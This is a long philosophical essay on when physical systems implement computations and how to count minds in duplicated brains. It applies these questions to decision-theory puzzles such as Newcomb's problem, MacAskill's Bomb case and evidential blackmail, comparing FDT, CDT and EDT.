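Putnam proposed in the 1960s that a system runs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two change in step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses this as the simple mapping account. For example, the morning sun might warm a rock from a temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and then T + 3. If we pair T and T + 2 with 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 with 1, then under this account the rock has run the same computation as a device that alternates between 0 and 1.

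In 1988 Putnam used a general version of this trick against computationalism. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and tries to answer it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Radiation from outside keeps changing a rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice. We can label the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. To make the rock run an automaton that goes ABABABA, Putnam defines a physical state *a* as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and *b* as "s2, s4 or s6", so the rock goes through abababa. The same method works for any finite-state automaton that takes no input, over any length of time. Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by a less detailed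 argument.

If running the right program is enough for having a mind, and every rock runs every program, then every rock has a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to give up computationalism. If rocks did run every program, both responses to predictors would fail too. Every rock would contain an instance of the player's mind, so the player could be almost certain that they weren't the original, and under FDT they would be choosing for every rock as well.

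### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers objects that Putnam's pairing describes only what the rock happened to do. For a system to run a program, it must also be true that *if* the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would go into state *b*. The warming rock fails this test, because at temperature T it might cool instead if evening were coming on. Some critics object that a state like "s1, s3, s5 or s7" is unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out Putnam's pairing.

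The requirement also covers states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose an automaton's rules are that A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to itself. A machine that starts in A will never reach C, but it isn't running this automaton unless it would go to D if it were in C.

Chalmers then shows that even this isn't enough. Suppose a rock contains a clock, meaning some part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, meaning some part that stays in whatever position it is in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch on the surface as the dial. We can now label the rock's states like this:

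| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | D | D |

The dial is actually at 1, so the rock goes through ABAB. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D and stayed there, as the rules require. With enough dial positions, the rock can run any automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers's solution is to change the kind of automaton. In an ordinary finite-state automaton, a state is just a label with no internal structure, whereas the state of a brain consists of the states of billions of neurons. In a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), each state is a list of substates, and the rules give the next value of every item on the list. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets two conditions:

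1. It has a separate physical part for each item on the list, and the states of that part correspond to the item's possible values.
2. For every combination of values and every input, if the parts were in that combination and received that input, this would cause them to move into the combination that the rules give next.

A counter with two switches, X and Y, shows the difference. X flips at every step, and Y flips whenever X was on. If we write Y first, the counter goes from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. A rock with a clock in it can also pass through four states that we label in that order. But suppose someone turns Y on when the counter is at 01, leaving X alone. The counter is now at 11 and will go to 00 next. Nobody can do this to the rock, because both digits label the state of a single clock and no part of the rock corresponds to Y alone.

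The conditions become very hard to meet as the number of parts grows. A system with 100 two-way switches has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and each must lead to the correct next one. A system would have to meet far more conditions than that to implement the CSA for a human brain, and there is no reason to expect a rock to do so.

The separate parts of a CSA matter most here, since CSAs have no extra computing power. *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes Chalmers's remark that every finite CSA corresponds to an ordinary finite-state automaton with the same input and output. The post adds that the choice between them can be a matter of description. For example, a program that checks the format of email addresses can be described as reading single characters or lists of bits. But whether a physical device has a separate part for each bit does not depend on the description.

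In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects this use of what would have happened. It might seem suspicious if we imagine two computers that go through exactly the same steps, except that one has extra circuits for inputs that never arrive. If only that one is running the program for a mind, then removing idle circuits could end a person's experience without changing anything that actually happens. But if idle circuits don't matter, it is hard to say why Putnam's rock isn't running the program too. Chalmers's position seems stronger, because most people are surer that rocks don't think than that idle circuits can't matter.

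### Machines whose job is to compute

Even on accounts as strict as Chalmers's, everything runs at least some simple computation. In *Physical Computation*, Piccinini (2018) defends a narrower view called the mechanistic account. On this view, a system computes only if it is a mechanism (an organised set of working parts) whose function is to compute. The states it works on needn't represent anything.

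Suppose a pocket calculator has a worn circuit and shows 5 for 2 + 2. If only the pairing of states matters, the calculator is correctly computing something other than addition. On the mechanistic account, it is a malfunctioning adding machine. A rock can't malfunction in this way, because no part of it has the function of adding. Miłkowski also favours a mechanistic view in *Beyond Formal Structure*. He argues that replacing Chalmers's CSAs with a better abstract model wouldn't be enough, because such models leave out some of the causal structure of physical computers.

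In 2024 Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed another way to exclude the rock, the robust mapping account. They require that each physical state carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails this requirement because its physical states carry more. If you know that the rock is at T + 2, you know that it has reached its *second* 0, which you couldn't learn from the 0 alone. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* finds it unclear why anyone who accepts this account still needs the mechanistic one.

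### MacAskill's two calculators

Even after ruling out rocks as computers, we still have to decide when two real computers are running the same computation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 2 + 2, ours shows 4 and the foreign one shows –4.

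If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign to mean "positive", the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about whether their algorithms are the same. He concludes that FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates the player, because it recommends taking one box on one interpretation of the simulation's output and two boxes on another.

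A commenter on the critique replied that the calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different labels. Likewise, a simulation that outputs "une boîte" whenever the player outputs "one box" is still running the player's procedure. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, makes this precise. Let f be the function that one system computes and g the function that the other computes. They count as the same if there is a reversible relabelling r such that, for every input x,

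g(r(x)) = r(f(x))

For the calculators, the relabelling r leaves the inputs unchanged and switches the sign of the outputs. A relabelling needn't cover everything the two systems do. Two thermostats may share no circuitry and still turn on the heating under the same conditions, and a decision may depend only on that.

This seems to answer the calculator example. The predictor uses some rule to decide from the simulation's output whether to put money in the box, and reinterpreting the output doesn't change that rule. If the box is full whenever the player's procedure leads to one-boxing, the player has the same reason to take one box whatever the symbols mean.

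But relabelling is easy when a choice has only two options. If a traffic light is red or green, we can always pair its colour with what the player did after the fact. MacAskill raises a similar worry about the US economy. If some process in it had the same structure as the player's procedure, then under FDT the player would have to suppose that the economy changes with their choice.

*Pragmatic FDT* deals with this by having an agent follow CDT unless it finds a match that is probably real and that it can benefit from. The agent checks for a match using ordinary methods such as reading the code, trying many inputs and running randomised trials. Nobody has found such a match between a brain and the economy. Nobody can find one between a choice and a gene either, because the gene doesn't vary with the choice, so the agent takes both boxes when the predictor reads genes.

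Suppose experimenters toss a coin to decide which players hear a persuasive lecture in favor of one-boxing before the predictor examines them. A good simulation's predictions would change with the lecture, while predictions based on genes wouldn't. This test is useful, but a predictor that only asked who had attended the lecture would also pass it. More varied tests would expose that predictor, though no finite number of tests could prove that a predictor matches a player in every case.

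In *Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog imagines that you play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who was psychologically identical to you until the game began, and that the twin defects. If you defect too, you seem to be running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you seem to be running different algorithms, so you should have defected. On Chalmers's account, what two systems run depends on their structure and on what they would do, which is settled before either of them chooses. If the twins have the same deterministic structure and the same input, they can't choose differently. If they do choose differently, they already differed in some way or chance played a part.

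### Is it enough that one output reveals the other?

Another reply to MacAskill drops the question of whether two systems run the same algorithm. Perhaps all that matters is whether you can infer one system's output from the other's. If you know that someone has typed 2 + 2 into both calculators and you see 4 on one, you can expect –4 on the other, whether you call this one algorithm or two.

Taken at face value, this turns FDT into a form of EDT, because learning that you one-box can also tell you about your genes. Abram Demski, who is sympathetic to FDT and commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, acknowledges something close to this. He thinks logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims you haven't yet proved or refuted, is real progress, but he says it has so far produced only a kind of conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT.

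A defender of FDT could have the player hold fixed the initial physical conditions, including their genes and the design of the predictor's computer, and treat their choice as evidence only about the results of calculations. The player then learns nothing about their genes from the choice, but still learns what the simulation did. This gives the answers that FDT's supporters want in both cases.

The restricted rule has a problem because two calculations can be correlated without either being a copy of the other. Suppose a programmer gives a program a taste for chewing gum if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and sets a distant machine to damage the program if that same digit is even. The program knows this but doesn't know the digit. Chewing gum is harmless, but deciding to chew it is evidence that the digit is even and that damage is coming. The restricted rule amounts to EDT about mathematics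 and CDT about everything else, so under it the program should give up gum, which is the kind of advice FDT's supporters dislike in EDT.

A rough test may be enough for an agent deciding which systems will do as it does. Counting minds requires more than that, because whether a simulation has experiences shouldn't depend on which similarities somebody finds useful. Demski argues against MacAskill that if there is no fact about which computation a system runs, computationalism about the mind must be false. The standard for minds may be stricter than the one for decisions. Two programs can sort a list by completely different steps and still compute the same function, which is enough for FDT. On Chalmers's view, having the same mind also requires the same causal structure.

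### Do two identical brains have two experiences?

Suppose two brains, or two computers, have exactly the same structure and go through exactly the same states. Bostrom asked in 2006 whether there would be two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. The question is about experiences rather than people, since someone might think a single person could have two identical experiences at once.

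The probabilities players assign to being a simulation depend on Duplication. If Unification is true and a simulated player's experience is exactly like the original's, there is only one experience, with two physical bases. The question "Which one is mine?" then has no answer, much as Soares thinks.

Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no objection to making it. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks it probably is. Chance would then have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so if Unification is true, nobody could ever cause any new pain or pleasure.

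His second argument is that Unification would undermine evidence from measurement. For example, we believe that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin because instruments show that figure. In an infinite universe, some observers will see 3.1 instead, through faulty instruments or hallucination, but normally we can say that they are rare. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it, so seeing 3.1 would be as common as seeing 2.7. Our measurement would then no longer support the correct figure.

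These arguments show that Unification would be very hard to live with, but they don't quite show that it is false. Bostrom answers that consequences like these may be part of what it *means* to say that there are two experiences. He also appeals to the intuition that your experience doesn't depend on whether another brain has already been in the same state. Under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that a brain in a distant galaxy has already been in.

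The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you started at one end, you seem to finish at the other, yet there was no moment when you moved. Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about who you are, but it doesn't affect the number of experiences, because at every stage there are two working brains, each with its own experience.

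### Where does the second mind begin?

If copying a computer creates a second mind, there should be some point at which that mind appears. Bostrom imagines a computer made of thick copper wires that is running the program for a mind and its surroundings. He turns it into two computers in stages:

1. Signals pass along each wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat plane running down the middle of each wire. No current crosses it.
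3. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. They pull the two halves far apart and adjust the power supply so that each half has the current it needs.

They do the same to the memory and the logic gates, which carry out the simplest operations. There is one mind at the first stage and, given Duplication, two at the last. Drawing an imaginary plane can't create a mind, and moving apart two halves that already work independently shouldn't either. So Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation is added.

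The insulation changes only what *would* happen under other conditions, not where any current actually flows. Before it was added, current would have gone through the lower half of a wire if something had blocked the upper half. Afterwards, each half of the circuit could run without the other, on different inputs. Someone who thinks that unused possibilities can't affect experience will find it hard to accept that this creates a second mind, but they will also struggle to say when the second mind begins.

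The engineers could also start by doubling every logic gate and joining the wires again after each one. This creates no second mind, because a single gate does far too little to have an experience. As they lengthen the stretches that stay separate, some will eventually be complex enough to produce experience by themselves, and part of the original experience will then exist twice.

Unreliable parts make it harder to say whether a computer ran a program or only happened to look as if it had. Suppose each of a computer's gates gives the right output with a probability of 99 percent. On a run of 1,000 operations, it has about one chance in 23,000 of making no mistakes. Suppose it makes none, and goes through exactly the same steps as a reliable computer running a mind. We would say that it ran the program if its gates were almost perfectly reliable, as they are in real computers, but not if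 their outputs were completely random. Bostrom thinks it implausible that a whole mind suddenly appears at some exact level of reliability.

He suggests instead that the amount of experience increases smoothly. A computer of middling reliability might produce 0.85 of a mind, and one with leaky insulation between its halves might produce 1.78. The amount would not affect how an experience felt. A pain in the 0.85 case would be just as sharp, but there would be less of it, in the sense that two identical pains are more pain than one.

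The argument doesn't force anyone to accept fractions of a mind. No exact number of grains makes sand a heap, but we call a small pile a borderline case rather than 0.85 of a heap. Similarly, it might be indeterminate how many minds there are. Bostrom considers this view and replies that fractions could then be a useful way to make our concept of a mind more precise. But we would then be choosing to count minds in fractions, and the argument would not have shown that minds come in fractions.

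### A third mind from two copies

Pruss (2004) argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that the difficulty of counting minds refutes standard functionalism. He describes a mind as functionalists do, as a set of "boxes" that send signals to one another, where it doesn't matter what is inside each box. Suppose such a mind, A, is deterministic, and someone makes a duplicate, A*, far away. The two stay exactly in step.

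Each box of a third system, A**, consists of a box in A and the matching box in A*. A box of A** is in a given state when both halves are in that state, and it counts as broken if they ever differ. Since the halves never differ, A** goes through the same sequence of states as A. So functionalists should say that A** is a mind too, which makes three minds where there are obviously two. By the same reasoning, three duplicates would make seven minds, one for each way of choosing one or more of them.

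If Pruss is right about what standard functionalism implies, Dr. Evil and a deterministic Dup would together make up a third mind, partly on the moon and partly in the laboratory. The man reading the message would have to consider that he might be that third mind.

One objection is that a mind can't contain another mind. Pruss replies by imagining that surgeons replace a tiny part of his brain with an intelligent creature that does the same job. He would still have a mind, even though it contained the creature's. Another objection is that A and A* aren't connected, so they don't form one system. Pruss replies that we could tie matching boxes together with silk thread, or link the two systems' eyes and muscles so that they always received the same inputs and moved together. Neither change seems likely to create a new mind.

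It is also odd to call A** "broken" when both halves still work. So Pruss adds a man called Black, who watches both systems and will blow them up if they ever differ, in which case the combined system really would stop working. But Black never has to do anything, and it is hard to believe that he creates a mind just by watching with that plan in mind.

Chalmers's conditions rule out rocks, but they don't seem to rule out A**. A** has a separate, if scattered, part for every item in the automaton, and if we put those parts into any other combination of unbroken states, they would go on to the right successor state. The mechanistic account does better at first, since nobody built the pair to work as a single computer. It does less well once Black arrives, because the whole arrangement then has a purpose that depends on the two halves agreeing.

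Perhaps functionalists should separate what a system runs from how many minds to count. They could agree that A** runs the program but not count it as another mind, because two smaller systems that run the same program already do all of its work. The creature in Pruss's brain is different, because its thoughts aren't his. This rule gives the right number of minds, but functionalists would have to add it to their theory, and Pruss could fairly ask why it should be true.

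Pruss allows that his argument does not refute an Aristotelian kind of functionalism, which requires each box to have a single essence, or nature of its own. A box made of two distant halves may lack one. But an electronic replacement for part of a brain might lack one too, so a materialist who holds this view would have to deny that a person would stay conscious if chips replaced their neurons one at a time.

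Another of Pruss's arguments resembles Bostrom's copper computer. Pruss imagines taking one electronic mind and putting a second chip beside each chip and a second wire beside each wire. He then imagines cutting the joints between the two sets, one at a time. At the end there are two minds, and Pruss thinks there is no good answer to how many cuts it took. Bostrom would say that the number of minds rises gradually. Pruss rejects that answer, because a mind thinking about general relativity either has those thoughts or doesn't. He admits that his argument has a gap, because if some of the boxes work partly by chance, A** won't have the same probabilities of moving from state to state as A, so it won't be running the same system.

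### How the count changes the odds

Suppose that the Philosophy Defense Force has simulated Dr. Evil on a thick copper computer, and that he is certain such simulations are conscious. Refusing to surrender is worth 100 to him if he is the original and −50 if he is simulated, while surrendering is worth 0 either way. If the computer makes N minds like his, and he gives each the same weight as the original, his probability of being simulated is N/(N + 1).

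| Minds in the computer | Probability of being simulated | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (unreliable parts) | 46% | 31 |
| 1 (no insulation) | 50% | 25 |
| 1.78 (leaky insulation) | 64% | 4 |
| 2 (one sheet of insulation) | 67% | 0 |
| 3 (two sheets) | 75% | −12.5 |

So he should refuse if the computer has no insulation and surrender if it has two sheets, even though the same currents flow in both cases. The Force could therefore make its threat more effective by adding insulation.

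He may also be unsure how many minds one sheet makes. If he thinks one and two are equally likely, his probability of being simulated is about 58 percent under SSA (counting only minds like his) and 60 percent under SIA.

Newcomb's problem is less sensitive to how minds are counted, at least for a player who wants the original to have the money. If a sheet of insulation makes two minds and the predictor reads its answer from a randomly chosen half, the player is more likely to be simulated, but each simulated mind has less influence on the prediction. The two effects cancel out, as they do when the predictor runs several simulations and picks one.

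That balance can fail for halfers when they don't know whether there is a simulation. One example is the predictor that is right 75 percent of the time because it simulates the player only if a coin lands tails. If the simulation makes one mind, a halfer who follows CDT should take one box when the full box holds more than $3,000. If it makes two, the threshold is $4,000, and each further mind raises it by another $1,000. The balance still holds for thirders, whose threshold is $2,000 however many minds there are. A thirder can therefore choose between the boxes without knowing how to count the minds in the predictor's computer, but a halfer may first have to settle whether a sheet of insulation turns one mind into two.

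## What should you do when you can already see what was predicted?

In every version of Newcomb's problem so far, the player chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box. Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent. The left box holds $1,000, and the player can see whether the right box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. As before, the predictor put the million there only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

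CDT still favours taking both boxes, and now EDT does too. The player can already see what is in each box, so their choice gives no further evidence about the contents, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. FDT favours taking only the right box, at least when it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good predictor can work out which theory a player follows, so the right box will nearly always be empty for people who follow CDT or EDT, and full for people who follow FDT.

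Schwarz thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes. He accepts that most people who take one box leave with a million dollars and most who take both leave with $1,000, but these people faced different choices. Players who see a full box do better by taking both, and so do players who see an empty one. So whether FDT makes people richer depends on whether we count the million as won by the player's way of choosing or as part of the situation they faced.

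### What did the simulation see?

The player can see the money, but may not be able to tell whether it is real. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that whenever someone simulates us to predict what we will do, we should be unsure whether we are in the simulation. If we could tell, the simulation would no longer serve its purpose. With transparent boxes, the implications of this uncertainty depend on what the predictor shows the simulation.

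Suppose a predictor shows a simulation of the player a full right-hand box, and fills the real one only if the simulation takes that box alone. Suppose also that the predictor is always right, and that the player wants the original to have the money.

A player who sees a full box and expects to take only that box should think that the original sees a full box too. They are then equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If they are the simulation, taking one box gets the original $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 left beside an empty box. If they are the original, it costs them $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is

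1/2 × $999,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,000

If the player expects to take both boxes, the original will find the right-hand box empty, so only the simulation sees it full. The player, who sees it full, must then be the simulation and should take only one box. Taking both is therefore not ratifiable (someone who expects to do it would gain by doing otherwise), and CDT recommends taking one box even though the player can already see the million.

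The advice is different if the simulation sees something else:

| What the simulation sees | Advice to a player who sees a full box | Advice to a player who sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| A full right-hand box | Take only that box | Take both (you are the original) |
| An empty right-hand box | Take both (you are the original) | Take only that box |
| Two closed boxes | Take both (you are the original) | Take both (you are the original) |

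In the second row, CDT recommends taking only the empty box and leaving the visible $1,000, because a simulation that does this gets the real box filled. The original then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, so the prediction is wrong. The prediction is also wrong in the third row, because anyone who sees closed boxes when the real ones are transparent knows that they are the simulation and can safely take one. So a predictor that has usually been right about players who reason this way has probably been showing its simulations what the originals would see.

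No predictor can correctly predict a player who takes both boxes when the right one is full and only the right one when it is empty. A player with the opposite habit makes either prediction come true. A complete description of the problem therefore has to specify what the predictor does with each kind of player.

### A bomb in plain sight

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replaces the million with a bomb. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains the bomb, which is live, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She told you in a note that she predicted Right. You are the last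 person in the universe and nobody will ever predict you again, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left, which has the bomb. Suppose you would pay D dollars to avoid burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs you D dollars about once in a trillion trillion cases, while a policy of taking Right costs you $100 almost every time. FDT compares these policies in advance, and Left is better as long as D is below 100 trillion trillion.

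MacAskill thinks this breaks one of the most basic rules of rational choice, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. You don't need to calculate expected values, because nothing is uncertain.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that people whose theory leads them to take Left practically never see a bomb. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, one defender compares him to someone who looks only at the passengers of a plane that crashed and calls them foolish for boarding it. Abram Demski compares him to someone who blames a gambler for losing a bet at excellent odds. But the person looking at the bomb can still take Right, whereas the passengers can't get off a falling plane and the gambler has already placed the bet.

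Another commenter suspects that the example exploits a bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, although they accept far greater risks whenever they cross a road. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Someone following FDT would then pay $1,000 when they could pay $100, which is much less horrifying but violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

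FDT's advice also depends on taking the predictor's error rate literally. Someone who really saw the bomb should suspect they had been misinformed. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in everyone's left-hand box. Left is then the better policy only if D is below $100 million, so FDT would recommend Right to anyone who would pay more than $100 million to stay alive.

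### Could the bomb be simulated?

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken Left. In that case, seeing a bomb would mean that you are real and the predictor has made one of her extremely rare mistakes, so you should take Right. Even an updateless agent can agree, because it can plan to take Left when the left-hand box is empty and Right when it contains a bomb.

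In the harder version, the simulation also sees a bomb and reads the note. (The simulated note doesn't report a real prediction, since the predictor has to write it before she has made one.) If you care about the real person as much as you do about yourself, and the real person would take Left if it were empty, then what you should do now depends on what you expect to do.

If you expect to take Right, you should think the simulation takes Right too, so the real person is also looking at a bomb. You are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking Left would kill you if you were real and save the real person $100 if you were the simulation. Right is therefore best for anyone who would pay more than $200 to avoid burning to death.

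If you expect to take Left, you should think that the simulation takes Left too and that the real person almost certainly finds an empty box. Then only the simulation sees a bomb, except in about one in a trillion trillion cases, when a real person does too. Since you see a bomb, you are almost certainly the simulation. Left is therefore best, because if you took Right, the predictor would put a bomb in the real box, and a real person who thinks as you do would also take Right.

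Both policies are ratifiable, so CDT can endorse whichever one you expect to follow. One commenter argues that anyone who sees the bomb is almost certainly a simulation and should take Left. But seeing the bomb makes it almost certain that you are a simulation only if you expect to take Left. A lifelong believer in Guaranteed Payoffs expects to take Right, and has good reason to.

Choosing at random is more dangerous than always taking Left or always taking Right. If you toss a coin, there is an even chance that the simulation takes Right, which leads the predictor to set a bomb in Left, and then an even chance that the real person takes Left. The real person therefore has a one in four chance of burning to death. With a perfect predictor, the outcomes of always taking Left and always taking Right differ by only $100.

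Someone who takes Left because they think they are a simulation does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because the principle applies only to people who are certain what situation they are in. Taking Left violates it only if you know you are real, for example because you know the predictor analysed your decision procedure without creating a mind. In that case, CDT and EDT recommend Right whatever you expect to do, while FDT still recommends Left. So the possibility of being simulated can make it reasonable to take the bomb, but it doesn't defend FDT's advice in every case.

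It also gives someone who cares only about "me" no reason to take Left. As one commenter points out, the choice makes no difference to that person if they are the simulation, and taking Left kills them if they are real. Like the selfish player in Newcomb's problem, they can agree that binding themselves beforehand would have been better and still take Right.

### A letter about termites

Simulation can also change what EDT recommends, as in the evidential blackmail that Treutlein's title refers to. In one version, a homeowner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that their house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to put right. An honest predictor knows whether it does. She writes a letter demanding $1,000, and sends it only if one of these is true:

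1. The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
2. The house has termites, and the homeowner will refuse.

The homeowner knows this rule, and the letter arrives. Under EDT, they should pay, because paying would mean the house has no termites and refusing would mean it does. But paying doesn't remove termites. A policy of paying just ensures that the letter arrives when the house is sound, and it costs an extra $500 on average. Under both CDT and FDT, they should refuse.

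David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "managing the news", that is, choosing an act because it would be good news and not because it would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about EDT but think Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. The letter seems a better example, since EDT recommends paying for the good news and FDT recommends refusing.

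Now suppose the predictor always simulates the homeowner reading the letter before she decides whether to send it. Treutlein argues that this kind of uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because people then reason from a more impartial position, without knowing where they are in the story. Whether it is enough to make EDT refuse depends on how the homeowner assigns probabilities. If they want the real homeowner to keep as much money as possible, the results are:

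| Homeowner's view | Chance of termites if they pay | Chance of termites if they refuse | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain they are real | 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Unsure, thirding | 1/3 | 2/3 | $334,000 | $666,667 | Pay |
| Unsure, halfing | 1/2 | 1/2 | $500,500 | $500,000 | Refuse |

A thirder counts instances. If the homeowner is someone who pays, both the simulation and the original read the letter when the house is sound, but only the simulation reads it when there are termites. Paying is therefore still good news about the house. For a halfer, it is no news, because at least one instance reads the letter whether or not there are termites. The only remaining consideration is the $1,000, which a payer loses half the time. So EDT reaches the best policy here only with halfing, whereas CDT supported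 the best policy against the 75 percent predictor only with thirding.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Once people know where they are and what they will get, appealing to simulation can't reconcile the theories. The theories then differ on whether people should choose updatelessly, which means following the policy that looked best before they had their present evidence, even when that evidence now favours another act.

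Updateless agents use evidence in ordinary life just as everyone else does. They act differently only when something, such as a predictor, makes the results of one situation depend on what they would do in another. MacAskill objects that it would be silly to order an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer it to hummus, when you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Demski replies that an updateless agent wouldn't do this. It judges whole policies by its earlier opinions, and even by those opinions, "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado".

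A defender of FDT describes one such case in reply to MacAskill. A predictor offers you a bet and tosses a fair coin. You are due $2 if you win and owe $1 if you lose. The predictor pays a winner only if it predicts that they would have paid had they lost, and nobody can force a loser to pay. People who would pay make 50 cents on average, and people who wouldn't make nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who has just lost should keep the dollar. *Updateless Decision Theory* makes the same complaint about CDT and EDT in a similar problem, counterfactual mugging. When asked beforehand, followers of either theory see the value of agreeing to pay, but they refuse when the time comes.

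If the predictor simulates a loss only when the player has really won, a player who sees that they have lost is equally likely to be a real loser or the simulation of a winner. This gives them a reason to pay. Paying costs the real loser $1, but paying in the simulation earns the winner $2, so it is again worth 50 cents on average to someone who cares about both. Without a simulation, the real loser just has to decide whether to give away a dollar.

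In an example named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker is safe and would be $1,000 better off not paying. If the driver is a good judge of people, he leaves followers of Guaranteed Payoffs to die in the desert. Many people feel the hitchhiker should pay, but this may be because the hitchhiker owes the driver something, which is a moral reason and not evidence for a theory of rational choice.

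Bentham's Bulldog gives a version of the case without gratitude. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9 percent of the time wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no further benefit. If waking is valuable enough, FDT implies that the people who wake should cut off the leg when the time comes, even though refusing would not put them back to sleep.

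Schwarz has the same reaction to ordinary blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you will never be in a similar position again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He adds that a follower of CDT with enough pride would also refuse, because they would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay.

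MacAskill wants to keep what is useful in FDT by evaluating acts and people separately. On his view, a supporter of CDT can hold that defecting is the best act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that it's best to be the sort of person who cooperates if other people can tell what sort of person you are. He thinks FDT's defenders mostly describe the best procedure for an agent to run, while CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, so they aren't really competitors. The best procedure also depends on the world, and FDT would be a bad one to follow in a world where its followers were burned at the stake.

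Demski answers that the distinction doesn't remove the tension. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose how to make their later decisions, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick out the best acts. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that you can consistently want to commit in advance and still act on your later evidence if you haven't committed. Committing to pay while still in the desert would save the hitchhiker's life, but paying after reaching town no longer can, so the hitchhiker can choose differently in the two places while wanting the same things.

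A proposal from July 2026 is meant to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment, about what people should bind their future selves to do, rather than a theory of rational choice. A person makes one general commitment now, to do in future whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take the bomb, much as FDT recommends. They don't have to believe that they can change the past, or that taking the bomb is rational when they do it. They keep the commitment out of loyalty to their past self, as a person might get up early because they decided to the night before.

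This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, and MacAskill could accept much of it. But CDT gives no reason to commit for the sake of predictions that someone has already made. The proposal's defense is that nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of people today, but the predictor in Bomb died long ago, and a commitment made after her death could not have influenced her.

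A person might also be unable to keep such a commitment with a bomb in front of them, which the author regards as an empirical question about psychology. If the commitment binds them, they have nothing left to decide when they see the bomb. Otherwise, they can still ask whether to keep it, and a causal decision theorist who knows the bomb is real will tell them to pay the $100.

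## Can you choose well without a probability of being the copy?

In the cases so far where halfers and thirders choose differently, CDT has matched the advance-optimal policy only with thirding, and EDT only with halfing. A bet in the Sleeping Beauty experiment, where Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, shows why.

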